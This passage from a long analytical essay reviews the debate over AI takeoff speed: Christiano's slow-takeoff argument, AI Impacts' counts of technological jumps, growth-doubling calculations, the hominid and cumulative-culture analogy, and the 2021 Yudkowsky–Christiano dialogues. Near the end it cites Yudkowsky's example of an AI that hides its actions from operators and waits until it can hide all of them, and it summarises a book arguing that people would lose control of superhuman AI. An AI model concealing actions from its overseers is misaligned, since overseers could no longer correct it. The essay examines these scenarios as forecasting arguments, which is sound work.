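The logic is sound, but it needs a value for p that ignores the human case, which is hard to estimate for an explanation devised with that case in mind. The limit also assumes that the explanation makes a leap nearly certain. Suppose that evolution's indifference to usefulness would produce such a leap only one time in five. With p at one half, the ordinary view then gives the leap a probability of at least one tenth, so the evidence could raise the odds by up to tenfold instead of twofold. Christiano's reply shows that the leap is weaker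 evidence than it looks, but not how much weaker.

### How AI Impacts treated the same case

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published the day before Christiano's essay, starts with technology in general. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above the earlier trend, and it measures the jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years of progress.

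The researchers considered jumps of more than about ten years rare. At the time they had verified around five, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. They thought only nuclear weapons were arguably very important. They excluded the first appearance of a thing, because going from no scooters to one is an infinitely large but uninteresting jump. They also excluded measures that nobody was trying to improve. This second exclusion resembles Christiano's point about evolution, because it limits the claim that jumps are rare to qualities that people want.

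The page then reviews eleven arguments that AGI will be an exception, beginning with one about hominids. Like Christiano, AI Impacts replied that evolution does not seem to have been optimizing for the things humans are good at. They suggested judging humans by what evolution did favour, the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, it is unclear that humans improved on earlier hominids by more than those hominids had improved on other animals. If this reply is right, deliberate selection for human-like success should be able to produce something human-like but somewhat less capable with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

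AI Impacts added a doubt that Christiano mentions only in passing in his short version. Humans may have succeeded because innovations such as language made groups much better at thinking together, not because individuals became vastly cleverer. If so, the leap from chimpanzees to humans is poor evidence about what happens when engineers improve a single mind.

A related argument holds that humans differ from other hominids mainly in brain size, so adding hardware to an AI might bring disproportionate gains. The researchers answered that if adding hardware is a cheap way to improve a system, developers will have been using a lot of it for some time before their systems reach any given level of ability. Ability would jump only if the opportunity to make these cheap improvements appeared suddenly.

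They rated the hominid and brain-size arguments together as weak, but listed findings that could change their minds. These concerned which mental abilities are radically better in individual humans than in apes, whether evolution might have been indirectly favouring those abilities, how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than shared innovations, and how brain size relates to particular skills.

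Both essays considered several other arguments for a sudden jump:

| Argument for a jump | Christiano's reply | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve itself | A weaker AGI will already be improving itself, more slowly | Feedback loops are common and very rarely become dominant |
| AGI depends on one missing insight | Why should it? | People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare |
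| Developers can copy a finished AGI at once | A weaker AGI will have an intermediate deployment time | The copies will mostly replace copies of something slightly worse |
| A small gain can cross an important threshold | AI will pass the threshold of generality well before it transforms the world | People will already have spent heavily to reach a valuable threshold |

The last of AI Impacts' replies gives a reason why economic value should rise smoothly, which Christiano's short version lacks. If a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under that speed, manufacturers will be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach it. If they succeed, the speed of guns may jump, but the new gun also costs far more, so buyers do not see a huge jump in value for money. AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and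 did not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit it to some extent, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but the cost-effectiveness of bombing did not obviously do so.

That may not be very reassuring about AI. A country facing the first atomic bombs had more reason to care about their explosive power than their cost. The gun example also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is before they reach it. If nobody knows that a modest improvement will make an AI far more useful, competition won't bid up the cost of making that improvement.

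Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who wrote a post to accompany the page, found the debate disappointing because so few people had changed their minds. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, also distinguished a sudden jump from its consequences. She thought a small group or an AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, though this seemed less likely.

### The later count of jumps

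"Around five" was an interim figure. *Historical Continuity of Progress* (AI Impacts, 2019) describes the method of a larger investigation that ran from at least 2015 to 2019. The final tally, from 2020, covers nearly forty technological trends and lists ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it.

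The share of these trends that contain a jump is more like an upper limit on the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump than an estimate of it. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A trend can also run for centuries with a single jump, so a jump in any particular decade is unlikely.

But the count is a problem for the strongest form of Christiano's reply. Engineers were trying hard to build bigger ships and more powerful bombs, and ship size and bomb power still jumped. Trying to improve something makes smooth progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A defender of slow takeoff can answer that world output is a much broader measure than the size of the largest ship, and that a jump in one narrow measure rarely shows up in the economy as a whole.

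### Two different economic arguments

Christiano shares Hanson's gradualist conclusion, as Scott Alexander recognizes in describing him as Hanson's heir, but their arguments are quite different. Hanson relied on past changes of growth mode and on how innovations leak between rivals.

Christiano's basic argument requires none of this. It is about a sequence of products, each slightly better and more valuable than the last, and a single company could in principle make all of them. In the discussion of the essay, he said he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims and that they distracted from the strongest part of the case.

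They also read the growth record differently. In *Hyperbolic growth*, another post that he first wrote for Facebook, Christiano said that economic history strongly influenced his view of the future. He listed how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
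| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The economic doubling that began in 1995 was taking more than 20 years when Christiano wrote. He saw one accelerating trend, while Hanson saw long stretches of steady growth with rare breaks. No doubling on the list took much less than a third as long as the one before it, so the history since the year 0 meets Christiano's criterion. The last two entries fit the trend poorly, which is the usual difficulty with hyperbolic growth.

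A trend of this kind can become extremely fast without a break. The main distinction in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is between discontinuous progress and progress that is fast but continuous, which it says people often confuse. On Roodman's hyperbola, for example, a four-year doubling would finish about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would easily count as slow.

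### Would Hanson's transition pass the test?

A Hanson-style transition is much closer to the line. Neither man published the calculation that follows, and its growth path is only an illustration. Suppose the economy starts by doubling once every fifteen years and ends by doubling once a month, and that its growth rate rises exponentially from one to the other over five years. The final rate is 180 times the initial rate, so after t years the economy is growing at

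g(t) = (1/15) × 180^(t/5) doublings per year

Adding up this growth from the start of the transition gives the number of doublings so far:

N(t) = (g(t) − 1/15) × 5/ln 180

The first four-year doubling finishes about 2.6 years into the transition. About 0.09 of that doubling comes from slow growth in the 1.4 years before the transition, and the other 0.91 from the 2.6 years after it started. The first one-year doubling runs from about 2.1 to 3.1 years into the transition. So the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling does, as it always must when output is rising, but about half a year after the one-year doubling begins. On the strict reading of the test, this is a fast takeoff by a small margin. The same path fails the companion test, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, by about a year and a half.

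Hanson's own year-by-year example from 2004 gives nearly the same result. If growth is 6% in 2041 and steady within each year, the first one-year doubling starts in summer 2044, before the first four-year doubling finishes in January 2045.

A more gradual change would pass Christiano's test. If the growth rate took about eight years to rise by the same amount, the four-year doubling would finish just as the one-year doubling began. Hanson's view is therefore near the test's threshold, and a few years' difference in the length of the transition could determine whether it passes.

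The failure is clearer under his plain-sum formula. A new mode that doubles every month could grow from 0.025% of the old economy's size to roughly equal it in twelve months. In the four years before those twelve months, total output would have grown by only about 20%.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the same problem for AI more generally. AI might improve steadily for years but remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it transformed everything, so world output would show little sign of its progress beforehand.

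A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out how fast AI can grow before this happens. The calculation assumes that AI can fully replace human work, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to the level of human output. This nearly doubles the total, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

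If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling comes sooner, when AI goes from half of human output to twice human output. By the start of that year, total output has grown by only about half over the previous four years, apart from ordinary human growth, so the test fails. Passing the test therefore requires AI output to grow no more than about threefold a year. That condition is demanding for a new industry that starts small, though it would be easier to meet if AI added to the value of human work instead of simply replacing it.

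None of these calculations depends on who owns the AI. An economy of many competing firms could fail the test by growing too abruptly, as in Hanson's example. A single company could pass it by doubling world output over four years with one generation of AI, then doubling it again in one year with the next.

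## Did humans pull ahead through better brains or through culture?

Neither Christiano nor AI Impacts settled what changed when humans pulled ahead of the other apes. Individual brains may have become much better at thinking. If so, a fairly small change in the design of a mind produced an enormous gain in ability, and a small change to an AI might do the same. Or people may have become good enough at learning from one another to start cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits knowledge, adds to it and passes it on. The leap would then have come from a feedback loop between learners and a growing stock of useful knowledge. Developers already train AI on that stock, so AI may have entered the human loop after the big jump, but it may also start a faster loop of its own.

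### Henrich's feedback loop

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case for culture. He thinks genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, whereas an older view held that humans first evolved their brains and then changed through culture alone. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports that he regards the capacity for culture as something natural selection specifically favoured, rather than a by-product of intelligence.

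In rough outline, a group that knows how to cook, make spears and find water gives its children more to learn. Children who learn well from others then leave more descendants, so genes for larger brains, longer childhoods and better imitation spread. People with these genes remember and improve more of what the group knows, which increases the advantage of learning well. Henrich (2023) argues that after enough rounds of this loop, people came to depend entirely on large bodies of accumulated knowledge to survive.

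When tropical foragers spread out of Africa and reached the northern Eurasian steppe, they faced temperatures of −20 °C for months at a time. They needed tailored clothing, solid shelters and ways of making light and heat, which is more than one person could work out in a lifetime. Henrich calls a population that pools such knowledge a "collective brain". *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) extends the idea to political, legal and scientific institutions, which can make a crowd wiser or more foolish than its members.

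The loop has trouble getting started. A bigger brain uses more energy and is an advantage only if there is a lot to learn, but a group can't build up much knowledge without big brains. Henrich suggests that living on the ground got human ancestors past this obstacle. It freed their hands for tools and made it easier to find tools that others had left behind. It also forced them into larger groups for protection from predators, which gave them more people to imitate. Larger groups may have encouraged males and females to form lasting pairs, and so provided more relatives to help raise slow-growing, big-brained children. Henrich calls this part speculative.

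In his account, better individual thinking was not enough for humans to pull ahead. Brains still matter, because brain growth is half of the loop. Human history also still has a sharp break, because the loop was stuck for millions of years and then started.

The timing gives the cultural explanation some support. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that the human leap came long after the split from the chimpanzee line. People with roughly modern bodies and brains have existed for some 300,000 years, and farming for about 12,000. If better brains alone gave humans power over the world, the process took a very long time. But a defender of the brain account can reply that even people with excellent brains have to discover agriculture before they can use it, so the delay doesn't show whether better brains or culture made the discovery possible.

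### Apes and toddlers

The most cited comparison of individual ability is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was hidden, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following a gaze, understanding pointing or copying a demonstrated solution.

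| Group | Correct on physical tests | Correct on social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The children's lead was in the skills they would need to learn from other people, whereas greater general intelligence alone should have put them ahead on both kinds of test. Herrmann and her colleagues took the result as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special abilities for learning from their group that let children acquire everything else.

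The result is less decisive about adults. Some of the apes were fully grown, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Adult humans are far better than adult chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the study can't show how much of that later advantage comes from instruction and how much from a brain that keeps maturing. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tests.

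A cleaner test would change one factor at a time, for example by giving a chimpanzee a human upbringing to see whether access to culture is enough. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried this in 1931 by raising an infant chimpanzee called Gua alongside their son for nine months. Gua matched or outdid him on many tasks but never learned to speak. Later attempts taught apes many signs or symbols, but none of the apes learned to do science. People look to stories of feral children for the opposite case, a human brain without culture. These children do not show remarkable mental powers, but they had usually suffered severe neglect, so they are poor evidence. These cases weakly suggest that brain and culture are each nearly useless without the other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of human success belongs to each. For AI, it matters more which of them was missing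 before humans pulled ahead and how large a change supplied it.

### Can chimpanzees build on what they copy?

Chimpanzees have traditions, such as local ways of fishing for termites or cracking nuts, but adding one improvement to another is harder. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested this with a three-stage puzzle box. Each later stage depended on solving the one before it and gave a better reward. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and four more had reached the middle one. Capuchin monkeys did no better in 53 hours. Groups of three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage. The successful children taught each other, copied each other and shared rewards.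 The researchers saw little of this among the chimpanzees, although many had watched others solve the first stage.

More recent work narrows the gap between humans and chimpanzees. *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull open a drawer, hold it open and drop the ball in. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to do it over the next three months. So chimpanzees can acquire a skill that they apparently would not invent, which is one requirement of cumulative culture. The experiment did not test whether they could improve on the skill.

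Field data suggest that chimpanzees accumulate some culture in the wild. *Population Connectivity Shapes the Distribution and Complexity of Chimpanzee Cumulative Culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) compared foraging behaviour with genetic evidence of past migration across 35 study sites. The most complex techniques, which use several tools in sequence, were especially likely to be shared by populations linked by migration. This fits the idea that migrants spread techniques that were hard to reinvent, although neighbouring populations may also share habitats where the same tools are useful.

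Experiments show that a technology can improve without any one person getting cleverer. OpenEvo's teaching page *Cumulative Culture* describes a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues in which each person in a chain adjusted the previous person's wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheels got faster over several rounds, but the participants did not come to understand the physics. This supports Henrich's view that much of a society's competence lies in the process of copying and selecting. The experiment doesn't show that tinkering can produce every technology, and few people would expect it to produce a nuclear reactor.

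Together, these studies suggest that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a difference of degree in copying, teaching and cooperation, though such a difference can still have an abrupt effect.

### How a small gain in copying could start the loop

The value of culture rises ever faster as copying improves. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and then teaches it to one other. On average, the first failure comes on attempt 1/(1 − p), which is 10 for p = 0.90, 20 for p = 0.95 and 100 for p = 0.99. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, used the step from 90% to 95% in his 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on simulations by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland.

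One of Ngo's readers objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is simpler than building a house, so a species whose copying improves steadily might add one skill after another, without any jump in the total number of skills. Ngo agreed this was a good point but thought the accuracy of copying would matter more when one skill depends on another.

A further step, which is an illustration and not a model from the essay, shows where a real threshold could come from. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction p of what its parents knew and also discovers new things in proportion to what they knew, at a rate b. The stock of knowledge K then changes by

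K(next generation) = (p + b) × K(this generation)

If b is 0.06 and p is 0.90, the stock shrinks by 4% a generation, and the group ends up knowing little more than individuals can work out alone. If p rises to 0.95, the stock grows by 1% a generation and doubles about every 70 generations. A modest change in brains is enough to turn decline into growth, and Yudkowsky described the same kind of threshold for self-improvement.

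So the culture account is compatible with the claim that a small change in design can have enormous effects, and it explains how one could. But it places the threshold in a population's ability to keep and extend its knowledge, and AI may be in a very different position relative to that threshold than early hominids were.

### Ngo's doubts about Christiano's reply

Ngo used this evidence to examine Christiano's answer to the hominid analogy, which he called the "changing selection pressures" argument. He split it into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will keep selecting for whatever makes their AI systems more capable. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%, and stressed that both figures were very rough.

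For the claim about evolution, he asked why other animals have so little culture when they have decent memories and social skills. He considered three explanations:

- **Culture pays poorly until other abilities are in place (40%).** The sums about copying accuracy fit this, and so does the idea that culture becomes much more useful in large groups.
- **Culture would have paid, but natural selection had trouble favouring it (45%).** Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, listeners risk being deceived, and a teacher may get nothing in return.
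- **Cultural skills are complicated and need a long preparation (15%).** A human infant's ability to pick up a language may depend on a great deal of earlier selection for other mental skills.

Only the explanation that natural selection had trouble favouring culture really helps Christiano. If culture brings little benefit until some point, or needs a long list of prerequisites, its usefulness might rise abruptly even under a breeder who wanted it from the start. Ngo was uneasy with the selection explanation because animals have evolved plenty of altruistic behaviour, often starting among relatives, and language could have started the same way. He still gave it the most weight because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

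Ngo called a change "simple" if moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could produce it in perhaps 100,000 years, much less than the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. He proposed a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for progress towards a technological civilisation. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees might already be so far along that a sharp jump was inevitable. Christiano would expect the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar path. The puzzle-box experiments are relevant but can't settle this disagreement, because they show what chimpanzees lack and not how hard it would be to breed it into them.

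On the claim about people, Ngo argued that AI researchers can overlook a simple and powerful idea for years. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, much of the field dismissed neural networks, the approach that now dominates it. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

Christiano could answer that fields overlook ideas all the time and that large jumps are still rare, as AI Impacts had found. Ngo thought AI differed from most technologies because an automatic training process does most of the detailed design. Researchers understand the result poorly, so they are more likely to miss an important idea, and they may be unable to specify exactly the abilities they want. Computing power also keeps growing while an idea remains undiscovered. This growth smooths progress if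 ideas and computing power substitute for each other, but it makes the eventual jump larger if they multiply each other. In the second case, an idea that doubles the value of each unit of computing power adds a thousand times as much when there is a thousand times as much computing power. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the first case towards the second.

### The replies to Ngo

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had missed the main point, which was what selection favored. He wrote that simple changes had obviously made apes better at culture, since humans evolved somehow. But he agreed with Christiano that evolution doesn't select for culture's long-term benefits, and asked whether a monkey with a mutation for slightly more culture would have more offspring. People, however, can value the same ability for what it will lead to. Shah argued that even developers as clumsy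 as evolution would make steady progress if they judged each system by its usefulness.

He compared evolution to a physics student who eventually needs abstract algebra and picks it up quickly. Someone who measured only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, but it would be odd to say that the student had been overlooking algebra for years, because the student was studying physics.

Ngo answered that evolution could be described either as not selecting for culture or as selecting for fitness but doing it badly, and that Christiano's own essay had put it both ways. Shah agreed that neither description was wrong but thought only his own was useful for prediction. Shah is right that the target matters, and his argument would be enough if usefulness rose gradually with each small improvement, but Ngo doubted that it did. If early culture is useless, even a breeder selecting for culture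 has nothing to select. Similarly, a company can't reward progress towards an ability until some progress shows.

Shah also found it strange to say that clumsier researchers make jumps more likely, since deep understanding can produce jumps too, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo granted that ignorance can also make jumps less likely, because people who can't make big breakthroughs won't make sudden ones.

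Another commenter multiplied Ngo's odds for the two claims that Christiano's reply needs. Multiplying 50% by 30% gives a 15% chance that both are true, and so an 85% chance that the reply fails. This assumes that the claims are independent, which Ngo doubted, but even if they aren't, the chance that both are true can't exceed 30%. Ngo defended moving only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff by saying that he had gone several levels down into one argument, and at each level he became less sure that he was discussing the right thing. This seems reasonable, because if Christiano's reply fails, the hominid analogy loses an objection but gains no new evidence.

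Readers in the same thread disagreed about which answer would support a fast takeoff. One thought a lack of simple changes would support it, because it would mean that a real barrier had to be overcome. Two others thought the existence of simple changes would support it, because AI developers might stumble on similar ones. Ngo conceded that he had probably been too quick to treat simple changes as the crux.

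### Does a fixed stock of culture rule out a repeat?

Language models have had an advantage that no early hominid had. Their developers give them a large share of everything people have written before they do any work. Some gradualists infer that AI will not repeat the human jump. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Early hominids had little shared knowledge, so an aptitude for learning from others earned them little, and without that aptitude the knowledge could not grow.
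2. Once both started to grow, each raised the value of the other, and ability shot up.
3. Language models have had an enormous stock of text from the beginning, and developers have always rewarded them for making use of it.
4. The stock stays roughly the same size until AI itself adds a lot to it, so models face steady pressure to get better at using a nearly fixed resource.

This makes Christiano's general point specific. The change for humans was in selection for learning from others, which has been present throughout for language models.

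A related argument is that culture gave humans a huge gain that can happen only once. Genes pass on almost nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, and culture gave humans a second way to inherit knowledge. Each new copy of a trained model already contains everything the original learned, so AI has no similar gain to make from inheriting knowledge. On this view, an AI slightly better than people at building on past knowledge would join the human economy as a valuable worker rather than found its own civilisation, as humans did when they pulled ahead of other animals.

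Defenders of the argument grant that models might suddenly become much better at using the knowledge they already have, but think this unlikely because language models have improved fairly steadily. A stronger objection is that the argument holds only until AI contributes heavily to new knowledge, and takeoff is largely the period after that. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and programs, and this can teach a model methods that appear in no text.

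AI's own loop could then run much faster than the human one. In the illustrative model above, with b at 0.06, the stock doubles about every 70 generations in the human version (p = 0.95) and about every 12 with perfect copying (p = 1). That is about 1,750 years for humans, at 25 years a generation, and about six years for AI systems if a generation lasts six months. The number of systems taking part could also grow. But b, the rate of discovery, is unknown, and it may depend on slow physical experiments as well as on thinking.

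AI may still acquire a new way to pass on knowledge. If each copy of a model could learn on the job and share what it learned with every other copy, the gain might resemble the one that culture gave to humans. Whether that gain would arrive suddenly depends on whether a crude version of this sharing is already useful, which is Christiano's question. The fixed-stock argument is a good reason to expect that training on human text will not reproduce the hominid leap, but it gives little guidance about what happens once machines produce much of the knowledge they learn from.

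### How writers use the hominid case now

By 2025 the argument about the human leap had become part of a wider argument about thresholds. That year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. The book also uses human evolution to argue separately that training need not produce the goals the trainers intended. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because calories helped them survive, but people later invented sweeteners with no calories. This comparison would hold even if takeoff were slow.

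On speed, the If Anyone Builds It website's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably". It accepts that AI progress looks incremental on some measures, such as the length of tasks models can complete. But fission, which Yudkowsky had used as an example in 2013, also happens on a continuum, and a chain reaction still either dies out or grows. This is a fair warning against assuming that smooth progress is safe, and it applies equally to the culture and brain accounts. The comparison with fission can't show where the threshold for AI lies or whether AI systems and their human users have already crossed it together.

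Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, defends a view much closer to the original foom argument in his 2025 "Foom and Doom" posts. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is that the instructions for building the human brain fit into a small genome, that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that most of the cortex seems to run one learning algorithm. Yet people went on to develop farming, science, computers and rockets without any change to this brain design.

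From this he expects a new kind of AI that learns as brains do. He thinks a system as capable as a person might train and run on something like one consumer graphics card. He expects getting from the first clearly impressive results to superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two calendar years. He would expect this even without recursive self-improvement, because whatever makes the system good at AI research would make it good at everything else.

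Byrnes accepts that valuable technologies rarely improve suddenly because of an idea people could have had years earlier, though he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. Christiano also argues that an unfinished version should be useful first. Byrnes answers that smooth progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove and that allows impressive early systems while holding them well below superintelligence, and he can't see what it would be. In his view, language models can't be these early systems. They get most of their power from imitating human text, which he thinks limits them to roughly what people already know. He argues that brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, and would then pass the human level with little extra effort. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that language models have improved steadily because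 they depend on data and computing power, so their progress is no guide to brain-like AI.

He supports the contrast with the case of deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language and created one among themselves. He doubts that untrained language models would do anything similar. A commenter pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which untrained AI agents in a shared environment developed simple signals with interpretable meanings. The Nicaraguan case also partly supports Henrich, because the language came from a community of children in which younger ones extended what older ones had begun.

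Other commenters disputed the claim that one brain design explains all the achievements credited to it. Foragers burned land to attract game and encouraged the plants they wanted long before anyone farmed. Farming therefore extended inherited practices, although Byrnes says it has no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. Another reader asked whether anyone today really founds a billion-dollar company from scratch, given the knowledge and institutions founders start with.

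These objections don't refute Byrnes's existence proof, because some brain-like algorithm did make all of this possible. But they weaken the inference from a simple algorithm to a rapid rise, since humans had the same algorithm for most of the past 300,000 years without planting crops. Byrnes would reply that his machines could read what people have already discovered, think much faster and share what they learn between copies. These advantages help the machines acquire and pass on knowledge, so even his scenario relies on a form of culture to make the rise as fast as he expects.

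## What did the 2021 dialogues add, and what was conceded?

Yudkowsky gave his full reply to Christiano's essay in September 2021, three and a half years after it came out. Most of the exchange is in three long chat logs, which MIRI published with continuous section numbers. *Yudkowsky and Christiano Discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (sections 5.5 to 6.1) covers their argument on 14 and 15 September. The discussion continued the following week in *Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI Progress* (sections 8 and 9), where Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at Open Philanthropy, tried to identify where the two men differed. *Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI Predictions and Human Intelligence* (sections 15 to 18) covers the discussion they resumed in November.

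### A small change that opened many subjects at once

Christiano had explained the human leap by saying that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky thought this did not explain the important fact, which was that people can build a nuclear plant with brains that selection had shaped for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. Building a plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor ever faced, and natural selection could hardly have trained one animal in each of them separately. He concluded that the same mental machinery must work for all these subjects. Because natural selection works by adding genes, "and not too many of them", he argued that a fairly modest change must separate this machinery from a chimpanzee's.

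From this Yudkowsky concluded that some mind designs are possible in which a small addition turns a narrow system into one that can learn almost anything. It doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because it reached such a design blindly while selecting for something else. As an example, he suggested that chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts, memory for events and learned skills, and that adding some ability to reflect gives a human. An AI of this kind would have an advantage that no hominid had, since its owners could make its brain a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips.

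This is better than a bare analogy, because one instance is enough to prove that something is possible. But the change was small only when measured in genes. A few altered genes can enlarge a whole region of the brain, and engineers may find the equivalent change large or hard to discover. The genetic change also improved a brain that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that brain an AI would need to replicate first. If Henrich is right about culture, the gain came from both the brain's design and a population of learners, so it is weaker evidence about a single machine.

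### What has to come years earlier

Christiano can accept all of this. His position depends on a different claim, that some weaker AI will double the world economy over four years before anything overwhelming arrives. Yudkowsky argued that this weaker AI would have to be general enough to transform the economy, but not so general that more computing power would make it overwhelming. It would also have to come early enough for businesses to adopt it and for output to double.

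Both claims could be true. Developers might reach the very general design only after years of selling narrower systems, and Yudkowsky allowed that things other than humans might come first and "hang around for a few years". The hominid case does not show in what order engineers will discover these designs, or how commercially useful an unfinished version would be. Christiano's argument does not establish how long before the best AI a slightly worse one will arrive. Yudkowsky complained that it could be five days instead of five years.

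Yudkowsky thought a precursor with 95% of the technology could easily have less than 10% of the effect, because technology has to turn into ability and ability into results, and either step can be abrupt. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing methods but broke the trend in playing strength. An AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them. Self-improvement can also go from dying out to sustaining itself, as the chain reaction in a nuclear pile does at the critical point.

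He offered these as "non-ruled-out models" to show that similar technology need not have similar effects. They do show that, but they don't show that similar technology usually has different effects. Christiano answered in November that his rules were about "what is typically true". He expects few giant jumps in fields where many people are making steady progress, and he expects many people to work in any field that is worth a lot of money.

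Yudkowsky accepted one of the essay's technical points almost entirely, calling it "very plausibly true" that AI will first become general while it is still simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denied that such an AI would be weak. Early hominids couldn't do exact arithmetic, write code or access their own workings, whereas a newly general AI might be able to do all three.

He also objected to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff changes the world sooner. It does so only if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the big changes they predict may also come later.

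### Was a human more than a scaled-up chimpanzee?

Cotra asked Yudkowsky what would follow if the step from chimpanzees to humans had been mostly an increase in brain size. He said that would be "a pretty different world in a lot of ways". If evolution had just added more of the same tissue and got predictable returns, intelligence would seem less dangerous to him.

His evidence against this was that larger animals had not evolved human-level intelligence first. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human brains, and a large dinosaur could have fed some extra brain tissue more easily than a hominid could. Cotra asked whether anyone had done the calculation, and he had none to offer.

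Christiano thought the difference was mainly size or the number of neurons. As for elephants, he answered that they need big brains to operate big bodies, and Cotra added that they have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Birds are clever while using less energy than primates, so evolution clearly does not produce every brain an animal could sustain. Christiano also noted that brain growth had been accelerating in both primates and birds long before humans. He argued that if chimpanzees are already exceptional animals, whatever made them exceptional probably helped to make humans too.

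Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that algorithms improved between dinosaurs and humans, but not that they improved between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans was "not mandated by the model the same way". He still expected many genetic changes to brain circuits in that period, though he was less sure of them than of the older improvements.

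This is a substantial concession, because the hominid analogy depends heavily on the last step being short. If the important improvements in design were spread over a hundred million years, they look more like the gradual accumulation that Christiano expects in AI. The late burst of human power could still have followed such a long preparation.

Christiano also made a partial concession, saying he was "open to saying" that he was treating brain size and the design improvements that usually accompany it as one thing. As a rough check, he extrapolated the effect of brain size on IQ among living people down to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. This gave a result about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky replied that people with such scores mostly have damaged brains, not small healthy ones. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the range of healthy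 human brain sizes, so it is weak evidence.

### Would anyone have seen humans coming?

Christiano thought an observer would have had plenty of warning. He said natural selection was "going crazy with the brains" millions of years ago, culture was taking off hundreds of thousands of years ago, and it had sped up again by tens of thousands of years ago. Yudkowsky answered that hominids had little visible impact until about 20,000 years ago. He thought a sensible observer at that time would have pointed out that hominids could eat only as much as their surroundings provided, and that their hand axes were unimpressive compared with a wasp's sting.

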